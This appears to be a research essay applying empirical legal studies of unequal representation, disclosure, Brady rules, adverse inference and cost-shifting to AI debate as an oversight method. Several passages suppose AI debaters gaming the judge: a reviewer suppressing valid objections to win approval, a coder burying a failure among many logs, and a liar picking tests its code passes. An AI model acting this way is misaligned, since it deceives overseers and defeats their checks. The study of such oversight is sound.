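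The appointed lawyers had little financial reason to prepare. They earned a flat $1,333 if a case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. The public defenders were paid salaries, worked in pairs, and had access to investigators and their own fund for expert witnesses.

Familiarity with the judge, Galanter's third advantage, may even have hurt the appointed lawyers' clients. These lawyers depended on judges for their next case, and several people told Anderson and Heaton that judges preferred lawyers who did not take up much time. Familiarity helps a client only if the lawyer uses it for that client. An AI reviewer could face a similar conflict of interest if its reward depends on the judge's approval, and might learn to hold back valid objections that are tedious to check.

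Better courtroom argument may explain only part of the difference. Clients of public defenders were 21 points more likely to plead guilty, and they seem to have benefited largely by admitting to lesser charges and so avoiding life sentences. The defenders spent more time with their clients, which built the trust needed to recommend a deal. AI debate has no plea bargains, so the size of this effect does not carry over directly. The closest equivalent is conceding a weak sub-claim to protect the main claim, which also takes preparation and good judgement.

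### How much comes from knowing the law

Legal knowledge seems to explain surprisingly little of the advantage of having a lawyer. In *Elements of Professional Expertise*, Sandefur (2015) combined earlier studies of civil cases to find out why lawyers' effects vary so much. The University of Illinois reports that there were 17 studies covering about 18,000 cases. Lawyers made the most difference where they guided people through procedures that are simple for a lawyer, and where their presence helped courts follow their own rules.

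Sandefur calls this second contribution relational expertise, or knowing how to work with an institution's people and customs. In a busy court where most litigants have no lawyer, officials may skip steps because nobody objects. Sandefur told the university that a lawyer's arrival makes everyone stop and consider actually using the law.

This pattern suggests an easy way to help a weak AI debater, which is to have software enforce deadlines, reserve each side's turns and check that the judge has answered every objection. The weaker side would then not have to insist on its rights. This would not help a debater that cannot find the error in its opponent's argument. Most of the cases in Sandefur's review compare a lawyer with somebody who has no training, whereas two lawyers of unequal strength would both know the procedure.

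### Why simple comparisons mislead

Few of the studies available to Sandefur had assigned lawyers at random, so Sandefur estimated ranges of possible effects instead of single figures, and concluded that having a lawyer could have a very large effect. Greiner and Pattanayak, who are much more critical of such studies, reviewed dozens and found only two, both randomized, that gave trustworthy figures.

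Their objection is that cases with lawyers differ from cases without them in ways that court files do not record. Determined people may be more likely to look for a lawyer, and lawyers may pick the cases they expect to win. Both would make lawyers look more effective than they are. Judges may also appoint lawyers when they expect a severe outcome, which would make lawyers look harmful. Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski reviewed many areas of civil law in *Do Lawyers Matter?* and found that people with lawyers generally did better, except in juvenile court. Judges' decisions about when to appoint a lawyer may be one reason for that exception.

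The unemployment trial shows how large these selection effects can be. Across Massachusetts in 2009, claimants who appealed after a refusal won about 47% of the time. In the trial, such claimants won 70% of the time if they were offered the students' help. A researcher who compared these two figures would credit the students with a gain of 23 points. But claimants who contacted the same service and received no offer won 65% of the time, so at most about five of the 23 points came from the offer. Some of the claimants without an offer found help elsewhere, which may explain part of their success.

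Selection can also hide an effect. When Anderson and Heaton ignored the random assignment and used the standard method of earlier studies, public defenders seemed to reduce life sentences by 5 percentage points instead of 16. A developer who lets AI reviewers choose which code to examine would face the same problem, because a reviewer's success rate would depend on its choices as well as its skill.

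### Lawyers for whole groups of tenants

Newer research examines programmes that offer lawyers to everyone who qualifies. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* (Cassidy and Currie, 2022) used court data from 2016 to 2019 to study the gradual roll-out of New York City's programme for tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to lose possession of their homes in court or face an eviction warrant, and courts ordered them to pay less. A gradual roll-out provides weaker evidence than random assignment because other things can change at the same time. But the results depend less on which tenants seek help, and they agree with those of the earlier, much smaller New York trial.

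Aviv Caspi and Charlie Rafkin have since run a randomized trial of lawyers in eviction cases, which they discuss in Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026). A government fund for emergency housing aid expired partway through the trial, which helps to show whether lawyers achieve more when money is available to pay the landlord, as the legal aid staff's account of the first New York trial suggests.

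### Some outcomes must be wrong, but which?

All these trials measure how much a lawyer changes the outcome, not how often the court is right. Random assignment gives two groups of defendants about the same share of murderers. If 56.5% of one group and 45.5% of the other are convicted of murder, at most one of those rates can match that share. The two groups' error rates must add up to at least 11 percentage points, so at least one group gets the wrong verdict in at least 5.5% of its cases.

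Anderson and Heaton estimate that about 270 fewer people would have been convicted of murder if public defenders had represented all the defendants who had appointed lawyers. The records do not show how many of those people were imprisoned for murders they did not commit and how many were murderers whom better lawyers would have helped escape the right conviction. The calculation also assumes that each case has one right verdict, which is doubtful where a prosecutor may legitimately accept a plea to a lesser charge.

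Appeals do little to show whether the judges decided correctly. In the unemployment trial, higher bodies had ruled on about 32 of the judges' decisions and upheld all but one. But two tribunals can agree and both be wrong, especially if they rely on the same evidence.

The tenant trials have the same limitation. They count an avoided eviction as a success whether the lawyer raised a good defence that the court would otherwise have missed or skilfully defended a tenant who owed the rent. The results therefore don't distinguish gains in accuracy from losses. Most AI debate experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know the right answers and can report judge accuracy directly.

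A developer who does not know the right answers can apply the same arithmetic after swapping the two debaters' budgets. If the swap changes the verdict on 30% of the questions, the average error rate over the two runs is at least 15%. If the verdicts rarely change, the budgets matter little, but the judge could still be wrong both times.

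## Legal rules meant to offset unequal resources, and whether they work

Courts have long had rules meant to stop a party from winning just because it has more money or better information. Research on whether these rules work is patchy, but studies of criminal cases suggest that giving the weaker side more evidence helps little if it has no time to review it.

Most of these rules have a possible counterpart in AI debate. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, a forum post, compares the two fields directly, but it focuses on which evidence a judge should hear, such as the American rule that lets courts exclude relevant evidence that is too likely to mislead jurors or waste time. The legal studies of disclosure, lawyers, experts and costs do not discuss AI debate, so the counterparts suggested for those rules are analogies.

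### Sharing evidence before the trial

In American and English lawsuits, each side usually has to show the other its relevant documents before trial, which narrows gaps in evidence. Prosecutors often hold far more evidence than defendants, and many US states now make them share more of it. A Texas law passed in 2013 requires prosecutors to disclose nearly everything relevant.

Braun, Wright and Turner (2025), in *Defense Use of Digital Discovery in Criminal Cases*, checked whether defence lawyers looked at the files prosecutors shared with them. They used logs from the online file-sharing system for 64,413 felony cases in four Texas counties. Depending on the county, the lawyer opened none of the files in 4% to 27% of cases. These figures may understate neglect, because the study counted a case as accessed if the lawyer downloaded even one file, whether or not they read it.

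The usual argument against disclosure is that a richer party can overwhelm a poorer one with documents. In the county with the most detailed records, prosecutors shared an average of 33 files per case, and almost 300 in homicides. The more files a case had, the less likely a lawyer was to open any particular one. Lawyers were least likely to open files that took a long time to review. In the study's baseline robbery case, a lawyer had about an 85% chance of opening an image but a 19% chance of opening a video. Low fees and heavy caseloads are likely reasons, though some jailed defendants told their lawyers to skip the evidence and accept a quick plea deal.

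This may explain why wider disclosure has had little visible effect on outcomes. Braun and colleagues cite an earlier study by Grunwald, which found that the Texas law and a similar one in North Carolina had not benefited defendants in charging, plea bargaining or sentencing. OK Justice Reform's *The Truth about Trials* describes an experiment in which the amount of evidence people saw had no direct effect on whether they accepted a plea deal, but did affect their decisions indirectly, for example by changing how strong the evidence seemed.

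New York widened disclosure in 2020. Rodriguez (2025), in *Discovery Reform in New York*, reports that dismissals of minor charges rose in New York City. The law had virtually no effect on dismissals elsewhere in the state, according to Gothamist's *How discovery reform has affected New York's criminal cases*, and the city's increase was in dismissals related to pretrial deadlines. Many of these defendants may therefore have benefited from prosecutors' lateness rather than from the evidence itself. In 2025 the state gave judges more discretion over whether to dismiss such cases, according to CUNY Institute for State & Local Governance's *New York Still Needs to Address Discovery Reform* (2026).

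By analogy, AI debaters could share a searchable evidence store. Researchers have tried this, but only with debaters who had equal access from the start. Liu and colleagues gave both sides the same detective story and barred outside evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), every role works from the same packet of passages. The two agents in *Tool-MAD* (2026) have different search tools, but neither has a side to defend, and they stop as soon as they agree.

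A shared store would not close the gap if one debater had too little compute to read enough of it. Suppose an AI coder hands over 1,000 log files, one of which records a serious failure, and the reviewer can read only 50. A reviewer that picks files at random has a 5% chance of finding the failure. If an index narrows the search to 100 files that include the one with the failure, the chance rises to 50%.

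### The prosecutor's duty to hand over favourable evidence

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must give the defence evidence that favours the accused. In principle, this deals with the problem of buried documents, because the side that knows the files has to pick out what hurts its own case. But a court will overturn a conviction only if the missing evidence was "material", meaning there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result.

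*The Brady Materiality Standard* (Garrett and Gershowitz, 2026) draws on 808 rulings from 2015 to 2019. Courts found 81 violations. In more than 100 other rulings, they agreed that the prosecution had withheld favourable evidence but decided it was not material. So even when a defendant proved that the prosecution had withheld favourable evidence, the conviction stood more than half the time. The withheld evidence in these cases included more than 20 plea agreements with witnesses and five payments to them.

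Other estimates of the success rate are similar or lower. Stephanos Bibas found that almost 12% of 210 claims decided in 2004 succeeded. *How Courts Are Impeding Fair Disclosure in Criminal Cases*, a fact sheet from the defence lawyers' association NACDL, reports a sample of 620 decisions in which federal courts found violations in 22, or 3.5%.

These figures do not show how often prosecutors break the rule, because a defendant can complain only about evidence that has come to light. Hidden evidence of innocence contributed to 44% of the convictions in *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (2021), a study of the first 2,400 cases in a national register of exonerations. Such cases are not typical, since finding hidden evidence is one of the things that leads to an exoneration. Still, the ordinary courts seem to miss many violations. Garrett examined written rulings on 133 people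 whom DNA evidence later cleared, and found that 21 had made a *Brady* claim and only three had won. Defendants who win wait ten years on average, according to *The Brady Database*, by Garrett, Gershowitz and Teitcher.

The main objection is that the rule relies on the party with the most to lose from disclosure. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that the materiality test invites prosecutors to gamble that nobody will later think the evidence decisive. But McAward (2025), in *Understanding Brady Violations*, studied 386 violations and found that a substantial minority were good-faith errors. In 51% of the cases, the evidence never reached the prosecutor handling the case, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Two New Law Review Articles Highlight Cause and Effect of Brady Violations*.

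The analogous rule in AI debate would require the debater with more evidence to point out whatever weakens its own case. No debate experiment appears to have tested such a rule. A developer could enforce it better than a court can because the developer could keep its own record of every file the coder opened and every test the coder ran.

The weaker debater could get some of the same information by cross-examining an opponent that cannot see the rest of the debate, though it would still have to know what to ask. In the version that Shah and colleagues describe, the opponent has to say whether a statement is true or false, and the answer counts in the main debate.

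### Ruling against a party that withholds or destroys evidence

In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. The goldsmith did not produce the jewel in court, so the judge told the jury to assume it was of the finest quality. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. It protects a party that cannot get the evidence, and it rests on the same reasoning as the economic models in which silence counts against the informed side.

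Courts apply the rule cautiously because people also lose records by accident. Since 2015, judges in US federal lawsuits have had to find that a party meant to deprive its opponent of lost electronic records before telling jurors to assume that the records were unfavourable to that party.

Poorer parties may also keep worse records, so a strict adverse-inference rule could hurt the side it is meant to help. Suppose half of all parties are dishonest and always destroy the relevant record, while honest parties lose it 10% of the time. A party whose record is missing then has a 91% chance of being dishonest. If honest parties are disorganised and lose half their records, the chance falls to 67%. There is little direct evidence on whether adverse inferences make verdicts more accurate.

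Kenton and colleagues used a similar rule in their 2026 training experiments. They told the judge to mark a solution wrong if it relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, because the solver might cite results that did not exist. The judge had other instructions too, so the experiments do not isolate this rule's effect. The rule also penalised missing proof, not hidden evidence. A rule against hiding evidence would suit AI debate well if software logged everything automatically, since an honest debater would then seldom lose a record.

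### Lawyers and experts at public expense

*Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) requires US states to provide a lawyer for anyone facing a felony charge who cannot afford one. The rule addresses gaps in skill and money. The Philadelphia murder cases show how much the quality of that lawyer can matter. Critics say that states formally meet the requirement but pay too little for a proper defence.

The Texas records support this only in part. Public defenders worked in only one of the counties, where they opened no evidence in 19% of cases, compared with 28% for appointed private lawyers there and 27% for hired lawyers. In another county, hired lawyers did worse than appointed ones. But in the county with file-by-file records, hired lawyers were more likely to open videos. Braun and colleagues think this is because lawyers paid by the hour have more reason to spend time on videos than lawyers paid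 a fixed fee.

The closest analogy in AI debate is a matched compute budget. Self-play experiments such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* use one, but they do not show how much a weaker debater gains when a developer raises its budget. *Gideon* guarantees a lawyer but not one as good as the prosecutor, so in that respect it is closer to the fixed minimum of compute in doubly-efficient debate than to a matched budget.

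A lawyer may still be unable to challenge a specialist. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that a poor defendant must have access to a psychiatrist if sanity is likely to be a significant issue at trial. Many courts have applied the same principle to other experts. In the mock trial with fingerprint experts, a defence expert who had examined the print removed most of the prosecution expert's influence, which suggests that such help can matter greatly. But defendants first have to show why they need an expert, which can be difficult without one.

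By analogy, a developer could let the weaker debater consult a specialist model or order a few expensive tests. Nobody appears to have tested giving this help to only one debater.

### Who pays the costs

In England the loser of a civil case normally pays much of the winner's legal costs, while in the United States each side usually pays its own. Making the loser pay helps a poor party with a very strong case, because a lawyer can expect to recover the fees. It can also scare off a party whose case is good but not certain to win.

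Suppose an honest claimant has a 70% chance of winning £50,000. The claimant's costs are £10,000 and the opponent's are £100,000:

| Rule | Claimant's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | £25,000 |
| The loser pays all costs | £2,000 |
| The loser pays at most £20,000 of the winner's costs | £26,000 |

If the loser pays all the costs, a claimant with a 20% chance of losing will pay £4,000 more on average when the opponent spends another £20,000, even if the extra spending does nothing to improve the opponent's case. A cap on the costs a winner can recover removes this threat, and England has one in many smaller cases. It also protects most people who bring personal injury claims from having to pay the defendant's costs.

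Florida made the loser pay the winner's legal fees in medical malpractice cases between 1980 and 1985. The economists James Hughes and Edward Snyder found that plaintiffs dropped more claims, and that those who went to trial won more often. The dropped claims were probably weaker on the whole, but the findings don't show how many people with good claims also gave up.

A developer could similarly penalize the losing AI debater for the effort it caused its opponent. Rollups already do something like this with bonds, but no experiment with AI debaters appears to have tried it. Khan and colleagues imposed word limits on both sides, which are roughly like a spending cap. But word limits restrict only how much a debater says, so a debater with more compute can still use more of it to choose its words.

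### Equality of arms and the McDonald's libel case

European human rights law requires that each side have a reasonable chance to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to the other, a principle called equality of arms. The best-known example is *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), in which the European Court of Human Rights considered a libel case that McDonald's had brought against two campaigners over a leaflet.

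Helen Steel was a part-time bar worker and David Morris was an unemployed single parent. Legal aid did not cover libel, so they defended themselves, with about £40,000 in donations and occasional free help from lawyers. McDonald's spent an estimated £10 million, about 250 times as much. The trial took 313 court days and involved 130 witnesses and about 40,000 pages of documents.

Money affected nearly every stage of the case. The defendants could not afford daily transcripts at £750 each. After McDonald's stopped giving them copies, they bought cheaper ones that arrived three weeks late, which made it harder to question witnesses. They withdrew most of one appeal because they mistakenly believed they could raise the same points later. McDonald's had said that its private investigators kept no notes, and the defendants learned only during the trial that the notes existed. English law also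 put the burden of proving the leaflet true on the defendants, who had far less money.

The defendants still proved several of the leaflet's claims, including that McDonald's exploited children through advertising. In the simplest contest model of litigation, a party with a 95% chance of winning at equal spending would win only 7% of the time if its opponent spent 250 times as much. One case cannot test the model, but the result is consistent with diminishing returns to extra spending. The defendants also put in two and a half years of unpaid work, so the gap in resources was smaller than the gap in money.

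The European court considered what was at stake, how complex the case was and how well the defendants could represent themselves, and held that the trial had been unfair. The trial judge had rephrased questions for the defendants, and the appeal judges had done their own research, but the court decided that this help could not replace an experienced lawyer. In an earlier case, it had found that a journalist who had to prove one main allegation in a trial of about two weeks did not need legal aid.

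The ruling came almost eight years after the original verdict and does not establish that the verdict was wrong. In *McGoliath v. David*, Lillard thought the ruling might be a small step towards balance in lawsuits meant to intimidate. A week after the ruling, a minister promised to review its effects, but not libel law as a whole (Hansard, 2005).

A similar rule in AI debate would discard a verdict when one debater was at a substantial disadvantage. No debate experiment appears to have used one. Unlike a court, a developer can measure the disadvantage before relying on the verdict, for example by swapping the debaters' budgets and rerunning the debate.

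### Neutral experts and judges who investigate

A judge can also rely less on the parties. US federal judges may appoint their own expert, which helps when one side cannot afford a good one or when two experts contradict each other. They seldom do. In a survey the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about a fifth of judges had ever appointed an expert. The judges who had done so said the outcome almost always agreed with the expert's advice. This influence is also the main objection to the practice, because a neutral expert who is wrong may decide the case.

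The auditor in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* resembles a neutral expert. An advocate and a challenger pick quotations from the evidence, and the auditor decides what each quotation establishes. It is not shown which role proposed a quotation or whether that role classed the quotation as supporting the claim, so a reputation for skill cannot influence its decision. But the auditor rules only on the quotations they pick, so it may not help a weak challenger that overlooks the decisive passage.

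In many European countries, judges go further and direct the investigation themselves, much as in the Massachusetts unemployment hearings, where the offer of a lawyer made no clear difference. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that an investigating judge tends to settle on a familiar explanation too early and then notice mainly the evidence that fits it. He thought that hearing both sides argue keeps the question open longer.

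The analogous AI judge would have tools to run the code or search the documents itself. Experimenters have mostly tried weaker versions. Khan and colleagues used software to check quotations for the judge, and Rahman and colleagues let human judges question either debater. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the judge's instructions ruled out code, search and calculators for everyone. No published experiment appears to have tested whether giving the judge tools protects an honest debater with fewer resources than its opponent.

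Such an experiment would also need to check for Fuller's problem. A judge that can run only a few tests might choose tests that confirm its first impression, or that a well-prepared liar knows the code will pass. The experimenter could compare a judge that investigates before the debate with one that investigates afterwards, when the weaker debater has had a chance to suggest where to look.
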